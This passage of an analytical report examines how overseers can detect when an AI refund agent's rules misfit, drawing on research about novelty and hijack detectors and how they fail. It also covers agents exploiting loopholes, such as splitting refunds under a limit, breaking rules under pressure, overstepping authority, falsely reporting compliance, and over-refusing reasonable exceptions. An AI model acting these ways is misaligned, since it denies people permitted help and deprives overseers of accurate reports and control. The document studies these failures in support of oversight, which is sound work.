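The assumed rates of 80% and 5% are somewhat better than existing methods achieved in Wu, Cheng and colleagues' *GEM* (2025), which tested agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers by reading the screen. An unfamiliar task might be an instruction to use a function the device doesn't have. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar tasks, the best existing method also accepted 32% of unfamiliar tasks on browsers and 49% on smartphones. If the shop's misfits were as hard to spot as those tasks, only 9 to 12% of its alarms would be real.

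Wu and colleagues also propose a method that measures how far the model's internal representation of each screenshot and instruction lies from the centre of the training examples, then learns which distances are typical. The method was 89.5 to 100% accurate on the eight datasets. Perfect scores on five of them suggest that the familiar and unfamiliar tasks differed in some easily recognised way. On smartphone data, accuracy fell to around 30% with four of the other models they tried.

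Other researchers look for anomalies in the sequence of an agent's steps. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network to recognise plans that don't suit the task or are incoherent. Each check takes 32 milliseconds, so the network could run before each refund. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies caught, was 0.88 to 0.94 on test sets with equal numbers of normal and anomalous plans. Standard methods that learn without labelled examples scored no higher than 0.69.

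A detector looks much better on a balanced test set than it would in the shop. If precision and detection are both 90% on such a set, the false-positive rate is 10%. With five misfits in 500 daily decisions, the same detector would raise 54 alarms a day, and only 8% of them would be real.

*TrajAD* (2026) reports an average F1 of 82% for a model trained to find errors in agents' records, but the test used new examples of the same 13 tasks the model was trained on. General-purpose models without that training tended to treat the agent's actions as correct. Phi-3, for example, detected only 28% of the anomalies. These models often missed redundant steps when the agent reached its goal.

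*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined how such figures hold up in more realistic conditions. The detectors look for sessions in which planted text, such as an instruction hidden in an email, has made the agent serve an attacker. In 11 earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. The study recalculated precision, the share of alerts that are correct, assuming that attackers hijack 2% of sessions. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a normal one 88% of the time but would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of normal sessions moved its precision between 4 and 12%.

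The detectors also performed poorly on unfamiliar material. When most of the tools in a session were missing from training, the detectors that had performed best on familiar tools fell behind the others, because the new tools produced inputs that training had not covered. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this. Changing benchmarks hurt performance more, and every detector trained on the first benchmark ranked sessions from the second no better than chance. This included one design that was nearly perfect when trained and tested within the second.

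A language model prompted to judge whether each action served the user's goal did transfer, but at a 2% attack rate, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false. All these checks examined finished sessions, so even a correct alert would have come after the agent acted.

Stale rules are probably harder to detect than hijacks. A hijacked agent usually does something the user never asked for, whereas an agent following a stale rule, such as one that refunds a late parcel marked lost, uses its normal tools in the normal order.

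### Unfamiliar cases and misfits

Even a perfect novelty detector would be poor at finding misfits. Suppose it escalates exactly the 15 tickets a day that are of unseen kinds. One comes from a buyer who writes in Portuguese and another concerns a parcel sent to a lighthouse, but the refund rule works for both. If two of the day's five misfits are among the 15, then 13% of the escalated tickets are misfits, and the detector misses the other three because they look ordinary. Muhammad and colleagues treat detection as only the first step, after which an agent must work out whether the novelty is beneficial, harmful or irrelevant.

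Case A is the clearest example of a misfit that looks ordinary, but the detector might catch it if the record includes the date of the last scan. No reference case has a gap as short as two days between that scan and the "lost" mark, so the detector could escalate the first such parcel even if nobody had listed the carrier's search as a condition. However, the gap may be only one of fifty fields, and a score that averages over all of them may barely change. Advani describes the same weakness in methods that average over an agent's steps, because averaging dilutes the anomalous steps.

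In case B the parcel really is unfamiliar, so the detector can escalate the ticket before the agent decides, provided the seizure appears in the record. Once the overseer has dealt with a few seizures and added those tickets to the reference cases, the detector will stop flagging seizures. She should therefore write the missing clause before she adds the tickets.

In case C, the detector can flag the second $190 refund as unusual only if it has the order's refund history. Even then, an agent that gains from splitting refunds may settle on a way of splitting them that the detector doesn't flag. Of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one tested attackers who adapted to the detector.

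### Inverse reward design

A better detector would ignore the lighthouse and react to the seizure. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests a way to do this. A designer writes a reward function, which scores a robot's behaviour numerically, and the paper treats that function as evidence of what she wants. It is good evidence only about the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

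In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava. But a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so she may well have wanted the robot to avoid it.

Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote for features such as grass and dirt, w the weights she really wants, and M̃ the maps she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature the robot meets on those maps when it follows w̃. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well on their own maps, so that the probability of w̃ rises with exp(β w·φ̃). The number β expresses how reliably designers manage this. Bayes' rule then gives

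P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice might have written. With no lava on the maps, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. Some of the sets penalise lava heavily, so it goes around.

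Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took their instructions literally, even without a lava sensor. Both kinds did worse when their only information about the ground came from a classifier trained on familiar terrain. In another version, two sensors agreed on all the designer's maps, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

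The method would escalate a refund ticket when policies that fit all the reviewed cases give different answers for it. In case C, "at most $200 per payment" and "at most $200 per order" give the same answer on every reviewed ticket if no order ever had two refunds, but they differ on the second $190 refund. In case B, the shop may have meant to refund buyers whenever the goods don't arrive, or only when the carrier is at fault. Both policies cover lost parcels, but only the first covers seized ones. Every plausible policy gives the same answer for the parcel to the lighthouse, so the method would not escalate that ticket to the overseer.

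Case A remains difficult. "Refund when the carrier marks a parcel lost" and "refund when the carrier has searched and failed" now lead to different decisions, but the detector can recognize this only if the record includes some information about the search. The paper describes a related limit, which is that the method works poorly unless the candidates include something close to the true objective. Its experiments used small grids and simple weighted sums. A person or program would have to write the shop's candidate policies, and the quality of those policies would largely determine which misfits the detector caught.

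The robot's caution also has a drawback, since it avoids an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer questions instead of always playing safe. Asking would also address Hart's objection to guessing what a rule-maker wanted. If the shop has never decided who should bear the loss from a seizure, there is no true policy to infer, but the overseer can see what she has to decide from how the candidates disagree.

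## Whether the agent itself notices and asks

The shop's agent reads every ticket before acting on it, so it could be the first to notice when a rule doesn't fit. A novelty detector has only the fields in the record, but the agent also has the buyer's letter. Its language model's training data probably includes many examples of customs seizures and carriers' search procedures. If the agent notices the problem and asks the overseer, the overseer learns of it before the first wrong refund.

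To warn its overseer, the agent must notice that a rule doesn't fit the situation, treat that as a reason to stop, ask the overseer about it, and word the question so that she understands the problem. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, she would get a useful warning in only 41% of such cases.

The wording of the agent's question matters because people readily approve prompts. In case A the agent could ask, "Refund $150 on order 812?" The overseer would probably click yes, as people often did in Yan's experiment. The agent could instead write that the carrier marked this parcel lost two days after its last scan, when it used to wait at least ten, and ask whether the refund rule still applies. Her answer would then apply to every similar ticket.

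An agent that reads every ticket may still fail to connect them. If it starts each ticket with no memory of earlier ones, it can't use a buyer's letter saying that a "lost" parcel has arrived to question the next refund.

### How many questions a guarantee requires

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when an agent can stay safe while asking less and less. At each of T steps, the agent receives an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs over all the steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes payoffs, since in practice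 people learn whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

To use those answers in new cases, the agent needs similar cases to call for similar actions. If π(x) is the mentor's action for x, the assumption is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

In words, using the mentor's answer for another case x′ costs at most L times the distance between the two cases.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this assumption is not enough. If the share of decisions on which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections and picks the right action for each one independently, so the agent can't use an answer from one section in another. It has no answers for most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes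 so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

The result improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then gives each candidate policy a weight, reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It asks the mentor at random with a small probability to keep the weights accurate. It also asks whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough case. As T grows, both the agent's regret and the share of decisions it asks about go to zero.

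That share can fall very slowly. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of numerical features that describe a case. The table applies this to the 182,500 decisions the shop's agent makes in a year.

| Features (n) | Growth in questions | Share of a year's decisions | Growth in decisions needed to halve the share |
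|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(5/6) | 13% | 64 times |
| 2 | T^(9/10) | 30% | 1,024 times |
| 5 | T^(21/22) | 58% | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | T^(41/42) | 75% | 4.4 trillion times |

These rough figures come from an upper bound for difficult cases, so a real agent might ask far less often. But the bound would give almost no practical assurance to a shop that described its tickets by ten features, because it would allow the agent to ask about three quarters of the tickets.

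The guarantee also requires a mentor who answers every question and has a fixed policy. Case A breaks the fixed-policy condition if the record doesn't show the date of the last scan. Two tickets, one from before the carrier's change and one from after, can then have identical records but need different answers. The agent finds an earlier answer at distance zero and has no reason to ask.

Plaut and colleagues' theorem requires a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest it might be better to avoid applications without one. In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had answered. A mentor who has to answer hundreds of questions a day may therefore not be as safe as the theorem requires.

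### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that uses pessimism to decide when to ask a mentor. The agent considers many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then judges each plan by the selected model under which that plan does worst. It lets the mentor decide when every plan might earn nothing, or when its current beliefs suggest that the mentor could earn noticeably more than the agent would in its own worst case.

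Let E be something that has never happened, such as the agent refunding a parcel seized by customs. Let μ be the true model of the world, and let μ_E be a model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, after which the agent earns nothing forever. No evidence gathered before E can make the agent doubt μ_E more than μ, so if β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

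Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent avoids ever being the first to cause E on its own with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the probability the agent gave μ_E at the start. The overseer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. But suppose the agent initially gave μ_E a probability of one in a million. A 99% guarantee would then require β to be within one part in 100 million of 1, so the agent would have to take extremely unlikely models seriously.

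The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter do not establish how long this takes. The agent must also start with a set of models that includes the true one, and its calculations are infeasible unless that set is very simple. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

Checking for precedent works well in case B, because the agent has never refunded a seized parcel before. It can mislead the agent in case A, because for months the agent has refunded parcels marked lost with the overseer's approval. The guarantee helps in case A only if the agent can tell the new refunds from the old ones. If the record includes the last scan, refunding a parcel marked lost after two days is also unprecedented.

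### Conflicts between sound rules

Sometimes each rule fits the situation but the agent can't follow them all. Suppose the shop requires the agent to pay refunds within 24 hours and to record the carrier's reference number with each one. If the carrier's website is down for two days, the agent has to break one of the rules.

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) distinguishes situational conflicts from rules that contradict each other as written. Designers can often find contradictions by examining the rules in advance, but they can't anticipate every way rules might clash in practice. Two duties may compete for the same time or space, or fulfilling one may make the other impossible. The agent may also lack the information to tell whether an action complies.

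Jones and colleagues outline a process in which the agent recognises that a conflict is new, classifies it, looks for relevant information, compares courses of action, and carries one out while checking whether the conflict has ended. They stress that the agent has to recognise the conflict as new before it acts on its existing policy.

One example is an autonomous ship that has urgent orders to return to port when a sailor falls overboard. Searching uses fuel that the ship needs for the journey. In 1,000 simulated runs, a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning balanced the two well overall. But it sometimes headed back to port after spotting the sailor, and people generally consider rescue a duty once someone is in sight. A policy that never abandoned a spotted sailor did almost as well. Someone looking only at the average results could easily miss the first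 policy's flaw.

In another example, which resembles case A, a ship protects merchant vessels from pirates and can reach only one of four simultaneous attacks. A memo from its command reports that smaller vessels now carry water cannons, which previously only the largest tankers had. If the ship ignores the memo, it may protect a vessel that could have defended itself and leave another exposed. Jones and colleagues add that the same news would deserve less trust in a random social media post. The shop's agent would have a similar problem if an email about the carrier's new procedure arrived in a ticket, because the sender might be a buyer hoping for a refund.

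Their analysis offers little on how an agent notices such a situation. They list the knowledge an agent needs for every other part of the process, but for recognition they only note that it resembles novelty detection. They also did not test what people would decide in these situations. Their agent resolves conflicts on its own, which suits a ship facing pirates better than a shop whose overseer may not yet have decided which of her two rules matters more.

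### Models that refuse reasonable exceptions

An agent can understand that a case is unusual and still apply the rule literally. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) compared decisions made by 303 people in the United States and 13 language models. Each of ten scenarios gave a policy and a case that violated it to one of six degrees. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has asked the decision-maker to pay no more than $10, but the flour is priced between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version.

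At $10.01, 92.3% of people bought the flour, while the models nearly always refused. In another scenario, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn, and 72.7% of people accepted the return. People's decisions also depended on the size of the violation. 90.6% refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, but 59.6% agreed to one 0.01 miles outside. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and violation size, less often than Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

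DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to bring the models' refusal rates closer to people's. Telling the models to reason within an ethical theory barely helped, because they used the theory to justify refusing. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Further training on people's answers worked better.

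| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no answers from the same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations from the same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o much more than bare answers, although it received only 50 explanations for each scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. Bare answers worked slightly better for Gemini. The gains on scenarios different from those in the examples are encouraging because an overseer can't supply examples of cases she hasn't imagined.

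The study did not test whether models would ask, because it required a yes-or-no answer. In one of its refusals, GPT-4o proposed not buying the flour at $10.01 and telling the friend about the price. That is close to escalation, and sensible if the friend can be reached, but the study counted it as a refusal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Matching the average person is also a doubtful goal for an agent with one overseer. If 60% of people would approve a delivery just outside the area, the agent still doesn't know whether its overseer would, which is a good reason to ask her.

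A literal model refuses in these scenarios because the policies limit what the decision-maker may do. The refund rule instead permits payments, so an equally literal agent would probably keep paying for late parcels in case A.

Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tested a remedy that requires only a prompt, which tells GPT-4o to classify a rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline before deciding. The model gave the answer Khan considered right in 19 of 20 scenarios with the prompt and 16 without it. A difference of three scenarios is too small to establish much, especially since Khan wrote the scenarios and set the answers. The prompt also encourages the agent to decide for itself how binding the rule is, which the overseer may not want.

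### Recognising a bad rule without acting on it

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) come closer to separating what a model notices from what it does. They used a language model to help write 1,290 requests in which a user wants to get around a rule. In most of them, the rule does not deserve to be followed, for example because the authority behind it is illegitimate, its content is unjust or obsolete, or somebody is applying it unfairly. A control group of requests involves sound rules. They gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and another model judged whether each response helped the user and whether it considered the defect in the rule.

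The models helped with 24.6% of requests about defective rules and 4.2% of those about sound ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to the difference. They considered the defect in 57.5% of the 19,430 responses about defective rules. But they also considered it in 56.5% of the responses in which they did not help.

These percentages imply that the models helped in about 26% of the responses that considered the defect and 23% of those that did not, so thinking about whether the rule should be followed hardly changed what the models did. The comparison is imprecise because the judge tended to credit models with considering the defect when human reviewers did not.

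An overseer who chooses an agent for its willingness to break defective rules might get one that also breaks sound ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests about defective rules, more than any other model, but also with 33.5% of those about sound rules. Much of its extra help came from being more permissive in general.

Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, since the models had only the user's side and many requests called for information that could be dangerous. Even excluding those requests, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time. Pattison and colleagues tested chatbots that users asked for help evading someone else's rule. Telling an overseer that her own rule has a problem is a different task, and an agent might find it easier because it can report the problem without breaking the rule.

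Still, the results show why an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent will stop when it notices that a rule doesn't fit. The shop's agent could write in its notes that a parcel seems merely late, then cite the rule and issue the refund anyway. Choi and colleagues likewise found that agents follow flawed written policies. The overseer could reduce this risk by explicitly telling the agent to hold the payment and ask whenever it doubts that a rule fits. Neither experiment included such an instruction.

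### An agent that asks when no policy applies

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such an instruction. The system organises university seminars by emailing speakers and assigning them dates, following policies that the organiser writes in ordinary language. A separate language model compares each incoming message with the policies. If a speaker asks to present by Zoom and no policy mentions remote talks, the system asks the organiser whether to allow it or require the speaker to attend in person. When the organiser answers, "Zoom is allowed", the system saves this as a new policy and applies it to later requests.

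Long and colleagues tested the detector on 100 scenarios. A model with only a general instruction classified 79% of them correctly. Adding examples raised this to 88%, and adding the existing policies raised it to 93%. Without the policies, the model tended to flag harmless messages or overlook subtle gaps.

Because most of the shop's tickets are ordinary, a detector with 93% accuracy could still ask mostly unnecessary questions. Suppose 15 of the 500 daily tickets fall outside the rules, and the detector is right 93% of the time about both kinds. It would ask about 14 of the 15, plus 34 that the rules already cover. The overseer would get 48 questions a day, 29% of them necessary. That proportion is far better than the novelty detectors achieved, but the test covered seminar invitations, a narrow subject, and may not predict how the detector would do elsewhere.

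Ten people used the system in simulations on two consecutive days. They became more comfortable leaving work to it, and several valued that it stopped when it was unsure. But one participant said they now only skimmed its other features because the system flagged issues. If other overseers react the same way, a detector that catches most gaps could make the remaining ones harder to find.

Two organisers also used the system for three real events. They approved every action and could have caught problems that the detector missed, so the deployments don't show how the system would perform when acting alone. The organisers had refined their policies in simulations beforehand, but still had to adjust them when real speakers behaved unexpectedly.

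The detector checks whether any policy covers a message. This is the right check for case B, but it misses the stale rule in case A because the rule's wording still applies. The agent needs a separate instruction to check whether the reason for the rule still holds.

### What users complain about

Users report problems both with agents that ask too little and with agents that ask too much. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to find failures, meaning cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and it found 6,623 in 4,367 posts. In 276 of these failures, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have gone ahead.

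These numbers do not show that agents fail to ask three times as often as they ask needlessly. People are more likely to write about a deleted folder than an unnecessary prompt, but they also see every needless question and may never learn that an agent skipped a necessary one. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported each type of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

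Only 35 of the reported failures involved an agent that kept to its plan after circumstances had changed, which is the category nearest to case A. Such failures may be rare, but they may also be hard to notice. The failures that survey participants considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If an overseer has heard no complaints about stale rules, that doesn't show that her agent asks when it should.

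### Late parcels, seized parcels and split refunds

The agent's questions work best in case B, where the buyer's letter or the tracking page mentions customs and the refund rule covers only lost parcels. An agent told to ask when no rule applies has a good chance of raising the problem before it acts, so the mechanism can pass the test. It can still fail if the agent reads "lost" as including a parcel that will never arrive, or if it refuses the refund because no rule permits one. The experiments on exceptions suggest that refusal is the more likely mistake, and a refused buyer will probably at least complain.

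In case A the agent has to question a rule that clearly applies. If the record includes the last scan, the agent could question the rule at the first late parcel, but this is doubtful because models tend to follow rules literally.

An agent that rarely asks could still shorten the delay in detecting a stale rule. If it questions the rule for one late parcel in 100 and handles 50 such parcels a day, its first question would come after an average of 99 wrong refunds, or about two days. The cheapest schedule of reviews would allow 850 wrong refunds. This comparison assumes that the agent's chance of noticing the problem is independent from one ticket to the next, but the tickets look much alike, so it may miss the problem in all of them.

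The overseer must also recognise which questions matter. If the agent also questions one in 100 of its other decisions, she will receive about nine unnecessary questions for each one about a late parcel. She is more likely to pick out the important one if the agent explains which part of the rule seems wrong, and if she can see several similar questions together.

Case C needs separate treatment because an agent that splits a refund may recognise the limit and have a motive not to mention it. In the other two cases, an agent that doesn't ask has overlooked the misfit or failed to treat it as a reason to stop.

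Plaut and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing in advance when the agent must ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent, if pessimistic enough, would probably not split a refund on its own, since nobody had done so before. But once an action has a precedent, even that agent follows the reward. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. If the overseer ever approved two payments on one order for a good reason, the agent would have a precedent for splitting refunds.

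## When the agent gains from the gap

In case C, the shop scores the agent on closed tickets, and the agent closes its ticket sooner by splitting a $380 refund than by asking the overseer. Here, an agent has a motive if its training, its instructions or the way its owner selects it rewards an action, whether or not the agent wants anything. A motive makes the agent more likely to find gaps in its rules and less likely to report them.

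### What search does to the odds

Suppose an agent could handle an expensive lost parcel in 1,000 independent ways, and each has a 0.1% chance of passing through a gap in the refund rule. An agent that picks one way at random will almost certainly miss every gap. But if it considers n ways and looks for the one that scores best, the chance that at least one of them passes through a gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

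With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. If the route through the gap also scores higher than the honest ones, the agent will take it, and probably do so again for the next expensive parcel.

Real routes are not independent, since many are small variations on each other. If the 1,000 routes amount to only 100 distinct ones, the chance falls to about 10%. Learning raises the chance, because an agent that has earned a high score near a gap will try similar routes more often.

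The search can also happen outside the agent. A shop might test 20 versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one that closes the most tickets. That could easily be the version that leads the agent to split refunds, even though none of the 20 included an instruction to look for gaps.

An agent's motive to keep quiet about gaps also changes what the overseer can conclude when it raises no concerns. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new rule has a gap. An agent with nothing to gain would report a gap 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, so its silence lowers the chance of a gap to about 2%. If the agent profits from gaps and reports only 5% of them, its silence lowers the chance only to 9.5%. Silence can even raise the chance, to about 12%, if the agent questions one sound rule in five because the rule slows it down but never questions a rule with a gap it profits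 from.

### Exploiting the wording

Splitting the refund follows the rule's wording, so it exploits a gap. Paying the whole $380 at once without asking would break a clear rule. Software that enforces the written limit stops the single payment but allows the two halves. Preventing the split therefore requires a better rule. If an agent breaks a rule, the remedy is stricter enforcement or a different agent.

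*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models exploit ambiguous requests. The researchers told each model to keep as many objects, such as pencils or gold rings, as it could while still complying with a user. The user then asked for "some". When asked directly, all the larger models said that the user wanted more than one. Yet in 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object. It generally did so whether it had ten objects or 10,000, and whatever they were worth. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but the Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to give more than one.

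A second experiment used card games with rules of the form "A and B or C", which a player can read in two ways. Each rule also appeared with its payoffs swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would score 50 out of 100 on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most, but still scored far below 100. The results of a version about tax law are harder to interpret, because several models judged that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less.

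These models date from 2024 and early 2025, each trial was a single reply, and the prompt stated the conflicting goal outright. The results show that some models can recognise what a user means and still choose a reading that suits their goal, but not how often agents do this in real work.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, removed the fixes, and built a simulated setting around each. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring plans more likely, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the removed fixes had closed. In the airline setting, for example, one plan was to buy a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the traveller's real destination and skip the last flight, carrying only hand luggage.

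Training explains only part of this. The untrained model exploited 54% of the loopholes when it wrote the same number of plans. It may have remembered some of them, since they are public knowledge, but memory is unlikely to explain everything, because in 20 invented settings with planted loopholes, the trained model found 52% and the untrained one 61%. A shop could therefore have this problem even if its agent never learns from its scores, provided the agent drafts enough plans and picks the best.

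When asked to check its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. Liu and colleagues used a single language model both to simulate each plan's consequences and to match plans to fixes. They present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of real damage.

### Breaking a clear rule to finish the job

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, with nobody available to add the second. In one version the rule was in an internal document, and in another the user stated it. In some runs, the researchers also pressed the agent to finish, with instructions at the start and up to six reminders if it stopped.

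Across the study's 13,968 runs, this pressure raised violations of document rules from 32.2% to 43.6% on average. When the user stated the same rules, violations rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. An overseer can apparently prevent many violations by putting a rule in the agent's instructions instead of a handbook. The choice of model matters even more. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

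The agents had usually read the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, it had appeared on their screens before they first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 178 violations that happened only under pressure. The most common route was an emergency exception. In 52 cases, the agent used the exception after the normal procedure had blocked it, and in another 11 it went straight to the exception.

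One agent noted that an exception was meant for payments the bank had returned, but used it to release a research grant that lacked a signature. It then reported that it had followed the documentation. The final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 of the 178 cases and disclosed the violation in only 67. The sample is not representative of all violations, but overseers have good reason not to rely on such reports.

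The study covers only open models running in one software framework. Lee and colleagues compare their results with the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In that attack, agents trained to be persistent increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

Saving money, like finishing a task, can lead an agent to break a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to recommend a supplier under a rule requiring environmental certification. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, 10 of the 12 models always complied. Seven models complied less often when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the price difference between the cheapest certified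 and uncertified suppliers, so with an audit unlikely, a model that treated the fine as just another cost would take the risk.

These agents mentioned breaking the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Reading an agent's stated reasoning may therefore reveal a clear breach that its final report leaves out, but the overseer still depends on the agent writing it down.

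### Completed tasks as evidence

The shop might assume that an agent with a good record of completed tickets follows its rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. The agent can complete every task without exceeding its authority. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there.

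Agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software framework. It was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion was practically no guide to whether an agent had kept to its authority. More reasoning effort made no significant difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

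Agents that asked the user a question before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software framework, reasoning effort and subject area. It may still reflect the kinds of tasks that prompt questions, so requiring agents to ask might reduce overstepping by less than this difference.

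*BABA-Bench*, by Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), separates results from procedure more strictly. Agents in its 47 simulated cases help patients obtain care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. The software checks each action as the agent takes it, to confirm that it has the necessary permission and evidence and is not on a list of prohibited actions. Fourteen models worked through every case three times, for 1,974 runs. They achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke procedure in 254 of those (28%).

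Of these 254 runs, 164 lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Some of the same runs were among the 126 that included an action or message that lacked evidence, and 88 included a prohibited action. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it both achieved them and followed procedure throughout in only 52.5%.

Many agents apparently failed because they couldn't find a valid route, so a motive to finish probably doesn't explain all of this. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a valid route to follow, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. An overseer can fix trouble finding a route more easily than an incentive to cheat.

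### Signals that do not depend on the agent's word

An overseer who can't rely on the agent's reports can still count its actions, provided that software outside the agent's control records them. Suppose two lost parcels a day are worth between $200 and $400. The agent used to ask about both refunds, but has now learned to split every such refund into two payments, one of which is between $180 and $200.

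The table estimates how long each signal takes to stand out. A signal stands out when its expected change reaches a level that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. An overseer who checks daily would need a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms, so the real delays would be somewhat longer.

| Signal | Normal count per day | Count once the agent splits refunds | Days to stand out | Refunds split by then |
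|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed the same day | 450 | 452 | 45 | 90 |
| Payments under the refund permission | 40 | 44 | 9 | 18 |
| Payments of $180 to $200 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Questions about refunds over $200 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ticket score responds slowest because only two of the day's 500 tickets are affected. Comparing the score with an outcome the agent isn't rewarded for is more useful. For example, if the agent closed tickets without solving the buyers' problems, both closures and repeat complaints would rise.

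That comparison would do little in case C, however, because a buyer who has received the full amount doesn't complain. The shop loses the overseer's chance to look at expensive claims before it pays them. If she would normally reject one in ten as fraudulent, the agent will pay a false claim about every five days, and the losses will take weeks to become noticeable.

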